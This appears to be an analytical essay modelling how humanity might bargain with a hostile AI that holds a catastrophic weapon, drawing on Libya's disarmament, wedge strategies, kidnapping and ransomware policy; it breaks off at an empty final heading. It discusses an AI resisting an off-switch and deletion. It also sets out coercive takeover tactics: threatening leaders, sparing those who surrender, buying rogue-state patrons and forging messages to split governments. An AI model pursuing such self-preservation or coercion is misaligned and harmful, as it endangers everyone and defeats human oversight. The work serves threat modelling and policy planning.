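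In the 1990s Libya was under sanctions for both its weapons programs and the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the two issues. United Nations sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing, while American sanctions would stay until it gave up its weapons programs. Libya handed over the suspects the next year, and the United Nations suspended its sanctions.

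Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. The invasion made American threats more believable, but it also made Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, suspect that the Americans would use the talks to disarm him and then overthrow him. The negotiators hid the talks from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked a deal. In October, American and British agents seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it, which showed that they already knew about the program and were not looking for an excuse to attack. Qaddafi's son later said that this convinced his father that they were sincere.

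The deal was almost finished in December when American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and Qaddafi hesitated again. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned to reassure him, and on December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

The promise lasted less than eight years. Britain had put it in writing in 2006, in a joint letter that ruled out the use of force. But in 2011, during Libya's civil war, the United States, Britain and their allies bombed Qaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him. In the accounts of the American decision that Pauly examined, President Obama's senior advisers, who were worried about a massacre, don't appear to have raised the 2003 deal.

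An AI's promise could fail in the same way. The AI might make the promise sincerely and later find something it considers more important, or a retrained version might control the weapon by the time the promise has to be kept. An adviser who asks only whether the AI is lying would miss both possibilities.

The Libyan evidence is limited because few Libyan records are available and much of the testimony comes from American and British participants, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy. Pauly acknowledges that his theory can't explain why Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 although nobody had tried to reassure it. Iran also signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015, after seeing what had happened to Qaddafi, so a broken promise doesn't rule out later deals.

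Negotiators reassured Libya partly by separating their demands, but an AI with only one weapon to threaten people with would struggle to do this. If it demanded both chips and legal immunity, people who delivered the chips would still face the same threat until they granted the immunity. It would also have to vouch for other AIs and for other copies of itself. The AI could more easily copy the negotiators' use of intelligence, by telling people what it already knew about them so that they were less afraid of revealing something.

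### Whether power itself causes the distrust

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that strong states often fail to coerce weak ones because weak states resist to discourage later demands. The strong state could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but it tends to misjudge how much it would need to offer. In later work, which Cebul and colleagues summarize, Sechser found that targets resist more often when the challenger is nearby, has been aggressive toward them before or can project its power over long distances, all of which make further demands more likely.

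In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) calls the link this argument draws between unequal power and conflict "tenuous." Sechser assumes that the weaker state thinks future disputes are more likely than the stronger state does, and Debs sees no clear reason why it should. A target that expects more demands later can also hold out for better terms now. In Debs's own model, war happens because the strong side hopes to crush the weak one and never have to make concessions to it again.

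If Debs is right, people who expect further demands from an AI shouldn't automatically refuse the first one. They could ask for more in return, or agree to less. Debs's explanation of war also gives the AI reason to worry, since humanity is stronger at first and might prefer to destroy the AI while it still can. Better terms now can make up for later losses only if there is enough to offer, and there may not be when one side is gaining power quickly.

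### The bargaining range

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war to ask whether AIs and people could reach a deal. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* sets out the version of the model that Goldstein uses. Two sides have to divide something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that is left afterward.

Let p be the AI's chance of victory and d the share that war destroys. The AI expects p(1 − d) from a war, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. Humanity expects (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will give up any share that leaves it at least that much. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war if the AI's share is between

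p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The upper end of the range should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), the most humanity would give up to avoid a war. Goldstein misstates it as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what humanity would get from a war. The correct range is always d wide, because a deal saves whatever the war would have destroyed. With p at 0.3 and d at 0.2, the AI's share could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.44.

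The two sides can still miss this range if they disagree about p. An AI that put its own chances at 0.6 would want at least 0.48, but people who put those chances at 0.3 would offer no more than 0.44. Goldstein expects such disagreement, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and partly because many people would assume AIs could never be more than obedient tools.

The model only loosely fits an AI with one weapon. Goldstein has in mind AIs whose abilities match those of people in general. This AI could destroy a great deal but couldn't seize what it wanted afterward. Its weapon would mostly make d large, and its p would be low at first.

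### When the AI is getting stronger

The AI's p might not stay low. Goldstein points out that AI systems tend to improve as developers give them more data and computing power, that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and that AIs might speed this up by improving themselves. Any of these could raise p enough that the AI no longer had to respect a deal that was once acceptable to both sides.

An example with two rounds of bargaining shows the problem. In it, d is 0.2, and the AI's chance of victory rises from 0.3 in the first round to 0.95 in the second. If the two sides fight in the first round, the winner keeps the remaining 0.8 in both rounds, so humanity can expect 2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.12.

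If they make peace instead, humanity can get at most 1 in the first round, which is everything. By the second round it would almost certainly lose a war and would expect only 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, from fighting, so the AI could offer it just 0.04. Peace might therefore be worth as little as 1.04 in total even after the best possible first-round offer, and humanity would do better to fight at once.

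Both sides would gain from a different deal. If humanity got 0.8 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, it would have 1.3 in total and the AI would have 0.7, compared with 1.12 and 0.48 from a war. But the AI would have to promise humanity the 0.5, and by the second round nothing would force it to keep that promise.

The table changes one number at a time. The last column assumes that humanity receives everything in the first round and that the AI then offers humanity as little as possible.

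| Case | Humanity's payoff from war now | Humanity's payoff from peace |
|---|---|---|
| p rises from 0.3 to 0.95, d = 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| p rises only to 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| p starts at 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| War destroys half, d = 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.03 |

The second row shows why a smaller shift is safer. A gradual shift is also safer, because it gives the two sides time to adjust their deal. The third row shows that an AI that starts out stronger is easier to make peace with, because people have less to gain by fighting it immediately. Debs makes the same point about rising states in general. It implies that peace is harder to make with an AI that has only one weapon and is otherwise weak.

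In the last row, a more destructive weapon makes people prefer peace even though they expect the AI to take nearly everything later. A threat could therefore give an AI time to grow even if nobody trusts it. But the result depends on how much of the future is at stake. If nine rounds followed the first instead of one, people would do better to fight unless the war destroyed more than about 85% of everything. A bad deal will therefore look better to an adviser who considers only the next few months than to one who considers the next few decades.

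### Demands that add to the AI's power

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the territory would make either side stronger in the next dispute. For an AI, the equivalent concessions are computing power and permission to improve itself.

Suppose the AI's chance of victory would rise from 0.3 to 0.5 without new chips, and to 0.95 with them. If people refuse the chips but otherwise keep the peace, they can get up to 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, which is more than the 1.12 they would get from war. If they hand over the chips, that maximum falls back to 1.04. The chips might be cheap, but supplying them would let the AI change the other terms of the deal.

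A compromise would still leave this problem because, as Goldstein notes, allowing a limited amount of self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power. Offering money seems safer, but people would have to control what the AI bought, because it could spend the money on chips.

The AI would have the same worry about people. Goldstein thinks a deal over an off-switch would be unusually hard to reach, because an AI that accepted the switch would be weaker in every later dispute. If it gave up the weapon, it would be in Qaddafi's position, dependent on the goodwill of the people it had just stopped threatening. To get the AI to disarm, people would have to convince it that they wouldn't delete it afterward.

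### What could make a deal hold

Parties that don't trust each other often trade a little at a time, so that either can stop if the other cheats. People could deliver 50,000 chips in ten lots, but the AI couldn't surrender the weapon in parts. It could offer other things in stages, such as the location of its copies, but people would then be trading computing power for information they might not be able to check. Staged exchange works best for things that don't change which side is stronger, such as electricity and routine repairs.

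Capping the AI's capabilities directly limits the power shift. In the two-round example, peace becomes possible if p is capped at 0.85, because humanity then gets at least 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12, in the second round. Even then, humanity would need everything in the first round. A cap of 0.6 would leave room for the AI to get something in the first round. Goldstein favors limiting how fast AIs improve and ruling out self-improvement, but he notes no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. Inspectors could count chips, but they might not notice that the AI had found a better way to use them.

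A cap would also need a line that both sides could recognize. Schelling observed that countries limit their wars at obvious lines, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects AIs and people to share few such lines and suggests creating some, perhaps by giving AIs a territory in Antarctica. A simple rule such as "no new chips" would probably hold better than a promise to grow slowly, because even one new chip would break the rule.

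A third party could hold payments until both sides had done what they promised. The United States and Iran tried this in 2023, when $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil money went to Qatar in a deal to free five American detainees. Weeks later Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it, Pauly reports. An AI would have even more reason to doubt the third party, because every available government would be on the human side. Anyone who held the weapon itself would gain the power to threaten people with it.

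People would learn more from watching the AI dismantle its weapon than from anything it said or from inspecting its weights. Dismantling the weapon would lower *a* directly, but it wouldn't show that the AI had no second weapon or couldn't build another. The AI would lose its leverage, so it would probably refuse unless it had some other protection.

Legal rights might provide that protection. Goldstein proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought. If trade added 0.2 to each peaceful round, people could get 1.2 in the first round and at least 0.04 in the second, for a total of at least 1.24, compared with 1.12 from war. He also suggests giving AIs political rights within existing democracies or setting up a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight one another.

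Legal rights depend on someone enforcing them, and an AI with a 95% chance of winning a war wouldn't need to obey a court. Rights would therefore protect the AI at first better than they would protect people once it was that strong. Property rights would also let the AI buy the chips that people had refused to give it.

### Whether the AI would value a record of honesty

An AI that expected to need people for a long time would have a selfish reason to keep its word. Cebul and colleagues describe reputation as a kind of collateral, since a coercer that breaks one promise will find it harder to get concessions later. They give the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then built up a reputation for restraint through treaties. That reputation helped delay a Franco-Russian alliance against Germany for decades.

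An AI's promise becomes less reliable as the AI becomes less dependent on people's cooperation. Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a promise would gain the AI 50, and that people's cooperation is worth 10 a year to it. It should keep the promise if it expects to need them for more than five years. If it expects to manage alone in three years, it would lose only 30 by cheating, which is less than the 50 it would gain.

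The AI might value honesty for its own sake, perhaps because its developers had trained it to. That would be much better for people than honesty that depended on what the AI stood to gain. But if the AI had secretly acquired a weapon and threatened to use it, people would already have strong evidence that its training had failed, or at least that it would set honesty aside when enough was at stake.

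A good record would also help only if the AI that earned it stayed in control. People might trust a particular model because it had kept its promises for years, then find that its developer had replaced it or that a copy with different instructions had taken over the weapon. Bismarck's successors similarly undid much of his work. The AI could try to bind its successors, but people would have no more proof that this would work than that the AI would keep its original promise.

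## How a divided humanity would respond to demands

The bargaining model treats humanity as one party with one set of losses. Goldstein leaves out individual leaders and interest groups because nobody can say much in advance about their motives. But a real ultimatum would go to particular people. They would bear only part of the loss from giving in, and the AI could choose whom to ask.

### Who receives the demand

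The AI's developer might well be the first to receive a demand. Suppose D is 100 and the gap between q and *a* is 0.2, so (q − a)D is 20. (Figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.) If humanity's C for delivering chips is 30, mostly because the AI would be stronger for years afterward, humanity should refuse. The developer's staff would die in an attack like anyone else, so D is the same for them, but the company would bear only a small share of the long-term loss. If its own C is 5, it delivers the chips.

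The developer could also be too stubborn. Giving up ownership of the model, for example, might be a loss of 10 for humanity and 60 for the developer. The developer would then refuse a demand that humanity ought to concede.

A government would count the losses of all its citizens, but it would also think about its rivals. It might refuse to halt a military program the AI objected to, because a rival would keep its own. Or it might let the AI build a factory on its territory if it thought other countries would suffer most as a result. If the AI approached several rival powers at once, each would have to guess how the others would answer, and the AI could tell each of them something different.

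An individual leader's losses differ most from humanity's. Shulman told Patel that AIs with deep access to computer networks might know where leaders were, and could threaten to have them killed that day unless they cooperated. Suppose a leader values their own life at 100, puts *q* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.1, and personally loses only 10 by conceding. Conceding spares the leader an expected loss of (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 40, which is more than 10, so the leader concedes however much the country loses.

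A government could weaken this threat by making each leader easier to replace. If a concession needed the agreement of five officials, each with a deputy ready to take over, the AI would gain little by killing one. Each official might then face about the same chance of attack whether or not they gave in. The AI considered here might not be able to make such a threat anyway, because a weapon that kills a large share of humanity can't single out one president.

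### Sparing some and paying others

In Shulman's scenario, the AI could use even a weapon of mass killing selectively. If only the AI had protection against the weapon, it could share it with people who surrendered while everyone else visibly died. This would remove two weaknesses of a single catastrophic threat. The harm would arrive slowly enough for people to change their minds, and they could see whether the AI kept its promise to those who had already surrendered.

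Suppose a government with C = 30 and D = 100 starts with q = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3. Then (q − *a*)D is 20, which is less than C, so the government refuses. After watching the AI attack those who refused and spare those who surrendered, it might raise q to 0.9 and lower *a* to 0.1. Then (q − *a*)D is 80, which is more than C, so the government surrenders.

However, the AI would be killing people it might need, and it would have to stop its new clients from sharing the protection. A state could surrender, obtain the protection and secretly pass it to its allies, which would lower their D.

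The AI could also offer rewards. Shulman suggested that it could copy its weights to other countries and sell technology to states that had fallen behind, in return for workers, server farms and factories that it would control. If the United States and its allies were ahead, the buyers might be North Korea, Russia or China. The AI could hand over something useful immediately, so the buyer wouldn't have to rely entirely on promises. As the buyer's forces improved, attacking that country would become more dangerous.

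This depends on the AI having valuable knowledge as well as a weapon. An AI that had designed the weapon itself could probably design other things that governments wanted, but one that had merely got hold of a weapon might have little to offer.

Shulman's historical analogy is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Kokotajlo (2020) also finds the conquest suggestive in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, but warns that such cases prove nothing about AI. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. However, smallpox was also killing people on all sides, and an AI, unlike Cortés, would have no soldiers of its own.

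### Whether any state would accept

Patel doubted that any government, even China's or Russia's, would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He found it easier to imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent some servers. Shulman replied that "one might hope" so, but that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it did not want to harm anyone, that treating its partners well would require little sacrifice, and that if this government refused, another would accept.

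A government has less reason to refuse an AI's terms if it believes another government will accept them. Suppose each of ten states would lose 50 if any of them accepted and became the AI's patron, and that a patron would gain technology worth 25. A state that was sure the other nine would refuse would also refuse, because accepting would leave it 25 worse off. But if it thinks each of the others has an independent 10% chance of accepting, the AI already has a 61% chance of finding a patron. Accepting raises that chance by only 39 percentage points, which adds about 19 to the state's expected loss. That is less than the 25 it would gain, so it accepts. If all ten reason this way, each loses 50 and gains at most 25.

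Spier and Che's *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* models a version of this problem in which one defendant faces many plaintiffs and going to court has fixed costs. The defendant makes offers that set the plaintiffs against one another, and they settle for less than the combined value of their claims. They do worse when there are more of them, and worse still when the defendant approaches them one after another. They can protect themselves by compensating one another, by voting on settlements, or by agreeing in advance to reject offers that favor some of them over others. Courts can enforce such agreements between plaintiffs, but no court could hold a frightened government to one.

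An AI might be able to stop governments from cooperating without bribing any of them. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) lists sabotaging communication, along with bribes and penalties, among the ways an outsider can keep a group from cooperating. In some situations, each member would cooperate if it were confident that the others would. Forged messages suggesting that an ally was already negotiating with the AI could destroy that confidence. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on how to authenticate messages.

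### When division helps the AI and when it doesn't

Whether division helps the AI depends on what it needs from states. If it needs only one patron among ten states, and each has a 0.1 chance of accepting, it fails only when all ten refuse. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so its chance of finding a patron is about 0.65. If it instead needs all ten to refrain from attacking it, and each has a 0.9 chance of doing so, its chance of success is only about 0.35.

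| Number of states | Chance that at least one becomes a patron | Chance that all refrain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

An AI that depends on vulnerable servers probably needs at least one state to become its patron and no state to attack it. Suppose each of ten states independently has a 10% chance of becoming a patron, a 10% chance of attacking and an 80% chance of doing neither. The AI then has about a 24% chance of getting a patron and avoiding any attack.

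The second column of chances counts only states that could reach the AI's hardware. If three of the ten states that received the demand could do so, the chance that all three hold back is 0.73. An adviser should therefore list the states that could shelter the AI separately from those that could attack it, because the two lists may be quite different.

These calculations also assume that each state decides independently, which allied states don't. If the ten states formed two blocs of five, and each bloc acted as one with the same chances as before, the AI would find a patron 19% of the time and avoid attack 81% of the time. A united humanity is therefore harder to recruit from, but also less likely to contain one government that attacks while the others are still negotiating.

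If states copy each other's refusals, so that each public refusal makes the next state a fifth less likely to accept, the AI's chance of finding a patron among the ten falls from 0.65 to about 0.37. If they copy acceptances, its chance of finding a first patron stays at 0.65, but it may end up with several. The AI would therefore gain by making its offers secretly and announcing only the acceptances, and people would gain by publishing their refusals.

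Division can also make it harder for the AI to get a deal. Christensen finds in *Worse Than a Monolith* that divisions in an opposing camp often make it harder for a state to prevent or end conflict through threats and assurances. An AI could face the same difficulty, because one government might promise to leave the AI's servers alone but could not promise that its rivals would do the same.

### What wedge strategies have achieved

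A wedge strategy is an attempt to prevent a hostile alliance from forming or to break one up. The political scientist Timothy Crawford argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) that the wedge strategies with large effects work mostly through selective concessions. An expansionist state can offer its potential opponents enough to make them stay out of the way, leave the fighting to others or join the stronger side.

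Germany used an offer of this kind to detach the Soviet Union from Britain and France in 1939. According to *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, a chapter by Crawford, Hitler thought that Soviet neutrality would blunt an Allied blockade, and that the shock would probably make Britain and France abandon Poland. On August 23 Germany and the Soviet Union agreed not to attack each other, and a secret protocol divided much of eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland about a week later, and Johnson notes in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that the Soviet Union invaded from the east sixteen days after that. Britain and France went to war anyway. Germany attacked the Soviet Union too in June 1941, so any government thinking of becoming an AI's patron should worry that the AI might later turn on it.

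Threats can push a coalition together. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods during a political dispute. Australia moved closer to the United States, and in 2021 joined a new security pact with it and Britain. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarizes a study of this and five other recent Chinese and Russian attempts to weaken American alliances. The only clear success was Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Rewards generally worked better than coercion, which sometimes backfired, as it did with Australia.

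One success in six might be enough for an AI that needs only one patron. If it had a 1 in 6 chance with each of ten states, it would have an 84% chance of finding at least one patron. That figure is surely too high, since six cases are very few and buying Russian missiles is a much smaller step than sheltering a hostile AI. But even if each state would probably refuse, the AI could improve its chances by approaching several.

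At the event Lee describes, Crawford also suggested that a state trying to divide its enemies may do better with a modest goal. An AI might pay governments just to stay neutral. If this raised the chance that each of ten states refrained from attack from 0.9 to 0.98, the chance that all ten refrained would rise from 0.35 to 0.82. Neutrality would also be easier for a government to defend in public than an alliance with an AI.

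Izumikawa disputes the view that coercion is the weaker method, arguing that history contains enough counterexamples to need explaining. Izumikawa argues that states use coercion to split an enemy alliance when it seriously threatens them and they have too little to offer. An AI with a weapon and nothing to offer would be in that position. Coercion and inducements can also work in sequence. Andrew Taffer, one of the analysts at the event, said that the United States had split China from the Soviet Union during the Cold War by applying pressure first and offering inducements later.

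*The Strategy of Coercive Isolation in U.S. Security Policy* (Crawford, 2013) argues that isolating a country puts pressure on it, because a country without allies is easier to attack and would suffer more in a war. An AI could use small rewards to draw away a government's allies, then make its main demand of that government. People could use the same method against a country that backed the AI, cutting off its trade and military support until it gave the AI up. They would have to act before the AI's technology made that country strong enough to withstand the isolation.

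### Emergency arrangements at the end of 2026

Governments and companies would resist these tactics better if they could warn one another quickly and decide together. Some channels for warnings exist. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Several leading developers also agreed that year, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

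Such channels are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were as of August 31, 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions and organization, but fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There were also evident gaps in emergency response, cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. The assessment used public information and left out military uses of AI, so it could have missed secret plans, though plans that other governments don't know about would do little to coordinate them.

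Researchers have begun to write response plans. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists several from the previous year or so, by groups including RAND and Apollo Research, and describes the field as nascent. Gruetzemacher proposes responding to a hostile AI in escalating steps, first monitoring particular systems more closely and isolating them, then shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and finally cutting off power and other critical infrastructure despite catastrophic side effects. The harsher steps would need authorization at the level of national security. They would also need other countries' cooperation, because an AI could spread across borders, and a state that acted alone might have to violate its neighbors' sovereignty.

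Companies could help governments prepare for emergencies. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggesting that governments were unprepared for a major AI incident in the following one to three years. It proposes that developers share their accident scenarios with governments, which could use them in response plans and exercises. An exercise built around an ultimatum would show whether a company knew which official to call and whether that official had the authority to act.

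Even with reporting rules, governments must settle who decides. Crawford pointed out that NATO's unanimity rule lets a rival gain a great deal by detaching a single member, even a very weak one. Suppose ten governments vote on an emergency shutdown, and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting a necessary one. They would act about 35% of the time if all ten had to agree, and about 99% of the time if seven votes were enough.

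Letting any one government order the shutdown would be even faster, but more dangerous. If each government had a 5% chance of wrongly believing that a shutdown was necessary, at least one of the ten would make that mistake 40% of the time. Requiring seven votes makes such an error very unlikely when the governments judge the evidence separately, but gives much less protection if they all rely on the same faulty intelligence. A government that could shut down or attack the AI by itself might ignore the vote, so the rule would also have to satisfy the few states with that ability.

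## Whether a policy of never conceding would help

Governments could try to prevent an ultimatum by announcing in advance that they would refuse any demand backed by a threat. A target that never gives in isn't worth threatening, because the threatener runs a risk and gets nothing for it. The United States and Britain follow such a policy, called a no-concessions doctrine, toward terrorists who take hostages.

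A policy of never conceding doesn't have to be completely convincing to deter a threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden AI would gain 50 if people gave in to its threat and lose 20 if they refused, because the threat would have revealed it. It should make the threat only if it thinks the chance that they will give in is above 20/70, or about 29%. But an AI that people are about to delete has little to lose. If it would lose only 2 when they refused, it should make the threat whenever that chance is above about 4%, and few governments could make their refusal that certain.

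The doctrine also has a weakness, because conceding may look better than refusing once the threat is real. If q is 0.4, D is 100, C is 30 and *a* is 0, refusing has an expected loss of 40 and conceding has a loss of 30. A government that kept its word would expect to lose 10 more than one that conceded, and an AI could work this out before making the threat.

### Evidence from kidnapping

The American no-concessions policy grew out of an answer President Nixon gave at a press conference in March 1973. The terrorist group Black September had taken diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed two American diplomats and a Belgian official hours later. The RAND researcher Brian Jenkins (2018) writes in *Does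 the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Nixon's answer became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

The main statistical support for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries, including France and Germany, whose governments reportedly pay. For each group, they estimated how the monthly number of kidnappings responded when kidnappers won concessions. Depending on the group, concessions encouraged an estimated 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

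By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 cases of Westerners taken hostage since 2001 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137.

Those totals don't account for how many people from each country the kidnappers could reach. Brandt and his colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time. But Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda kidnappers were then active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons. Kidnappings of Europeans could have risen for that reason even if nobody had paid.

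Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador the next year, and eventually 70 for the Swiss one. In Argentina the government refused to pay, so the guerrillas turned to corporations, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI that expected governments to refuse could similarly make its demands of its developer instead.

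Jenkins gives three reasons why the doctrine might not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, not believe it or not care. With an AI, disbelief is the most serious of these problems. An AI that had learned from a large share of human writing would know about the doctrine, and it would probably care more than many kidnappers, who can get publicity from a hostage even if nobody pays.

When the doctrine fails to deter a kidnapping, it also seems to make the hostage more likely to die. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Hostility toward the United States probably explains part of the gap. The officials who refuse to pay a ransom are rarely hostages themselves. If they refused an AI with a devastating weapon, they would be risking their own lives and their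 families' lives, so an AI would have more reason than a kidnapper to expect them to give in.

### How governments have broken the rule

In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would persuade its allies in Lebanon to free American hostages. The allies released some, but kidnappers also took others. The United States had also been open to concessions before it adopted the doctrine. When guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione in 1970, American diplomats urged the Uruguayan government to negotiate and considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. The guerrillas killed him after ten days.

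Governments have also let others make the concession. In 1985 the hijackers of an American airliner demanded that Israel free more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations and 700 more after the last hostages were free. It said the earlier releases had nothing to do with the hijacking. The United States could still say it had conceded almost nothing. France announced a tougher line in 2010, but New America reports that France paid the Islamic State group in 2014.

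These exceptions show up in the figures that Jenkins takes from Brandt and his colleagues. Between 1978 and 2000, kidnappers won concessions from someone in 23.1% of cases involving American hostages, slightly more than the 20.2% for the ten countries with a reputation for paying. Between 2001 and 2013, the American figure fell to 10.7%, while the figure for those ten countries rose to 23.8%.

### Evidence from ransomware

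Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organization's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that among victims advised by Coveware, which Veeam owns, the share who paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis that show a steeper fall, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025.

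Not every source shows a decline. The security company Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average for the previous four years. Those victims can recover their files if they pay and receive a working key. Many of Coveware's recent cases involved only stolen data, and 15% of those victims paid. Part of the fall in Coveware's figures may therefore reflect a change in the type of attack.

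Victims seem to be refusing to pay mostly because they distrust the gangs. In 2024 police seized the LockBit gang's systems and found that it had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that some advisers had recommended paying because LockBit had a financial reason to keep its word. A victim who expects the same harm either way doesn't need a policy of never conceding in order to refuse. An AI that had already broken a promise would meet the same kind of refusal, and people would not be tempted to give in later.

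The number of attacks has not fallen with the number of payments. Computing reports that the number of attacks claimed by gangs rose by 50% in 2025, while the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000. A gang can attack many organizations cheaply and live off the few that pay. An AI that would expose its servers by making one threat can't do this, so a low chance of success should discourage it more than it discourages a gang.

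Some governments have tried to legally require victims to refuse ransom demands. The British Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) argued that restricting payments would give the country a reputation for not paying. On December 3, 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware cyber attacks* (2026) confirmed that the government would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The ban is not yet law and will go into a forthcoming National Security Bill.

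The British plan may not deter many attackers. The government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators it covers. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, doubted that most criminals would take a partial ban into account and thought it would probably take a full ban to get their attention.

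### How many later demands a refusal must prevent

In the example with q = 0.4, people lose 10 more by refusing than by conceding this time. If they would also concede to any later demand, losing 30 each time, refusing is better only when conceding now would raise the expected number of later demands by more than 10/30, or one third. For example, conceding might make one more demand over 33 percentage points more likely. The table shows how this threshold changes with q, again using illustrative numbers.

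| q | Expected loss from refusing | Extra loss compared with conceding | Further demands that refusing must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 40 | 10 | More than 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | More than 1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 60 | More than 2 |

If people also thought there was a 10% chance that the AI would attack after a concession, the extra loss in the second row would disappear. They would then have no reason to concede even if they expected no further demands.

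People can easily overestimate how many demands a concession causes. Infosecurity Europe's *Will the UK's Ransomware Payment Ban Work?* cites a study by the security company Cybereason in which 78% of organizations that paid a ransom suffered a second attack. But organizations that refuse to pay also suffer repeat attacks. If half of them did, paying would have added only 28 percentage points, which is less than the third needed to justify refusing in this example.

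The kidnapping estimates are percentage increases, so they also have to be applied to a baseline. If people expected 0.5 further demands on average after refusing, an increase of 64% to 87% would add between 0.32 and 0.44 demands, which is close to the dividing line. If they expected only 0.1, it would add less than 0.09.

A government choosing a doctrine before anyone has threatened it can also consider how many threats the doctrine would prevent. With the same numbers, it would lose 40 per threat if it always refused and 30 if it always conceded. Always refusing would therefore reduce its expected losses if it prevented more than a quarter of the threats. The doctrine could be worth adopting even though the government would lose more by keeping to it than by conceding if a threat came anyway.

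The case for refusing is weaker when D is very large. With D at 1,000, refusing would be worse than conceding by 370, so it would have to prevent more than twelve further demands to make up the difference. An AI could probably get everything it wanted with fewer demands than that. If the weapon could kill everyone, there might be no later round in which people could benefit from having refused. A doctrine chosen in advance would have to prevent more than 92.5% of threats to be worthwhile. People might still have good reason to refuse if conceding meant permanently losing control to the AI, but that loss should be counted in C, not as an effect on reputation.

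The case for never conceding is stronger when other AIs are watching. If a concession raised the chance of a demand from each of ten later AIs by 5 percentage points, together they would add half a demand on average. That is more than a third, although no single AI would add enough to matter.

Later AIs would also see what happened after a refusal. If the first AI carried out its threat and killed millions of people, later AIs might expect the survivors to give in next time. If people refused and then shut the first AI down safely, later AIs would learn that threats are dangerous to make. Jenkins found that kidnappings fell mainly where the authorities caught the kidnappers and destroyed their groups, whatever the policy on concessions. Similarly, what happened to the first AI might matter more to later ones than whether it got its chips.

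### If both sides commit first

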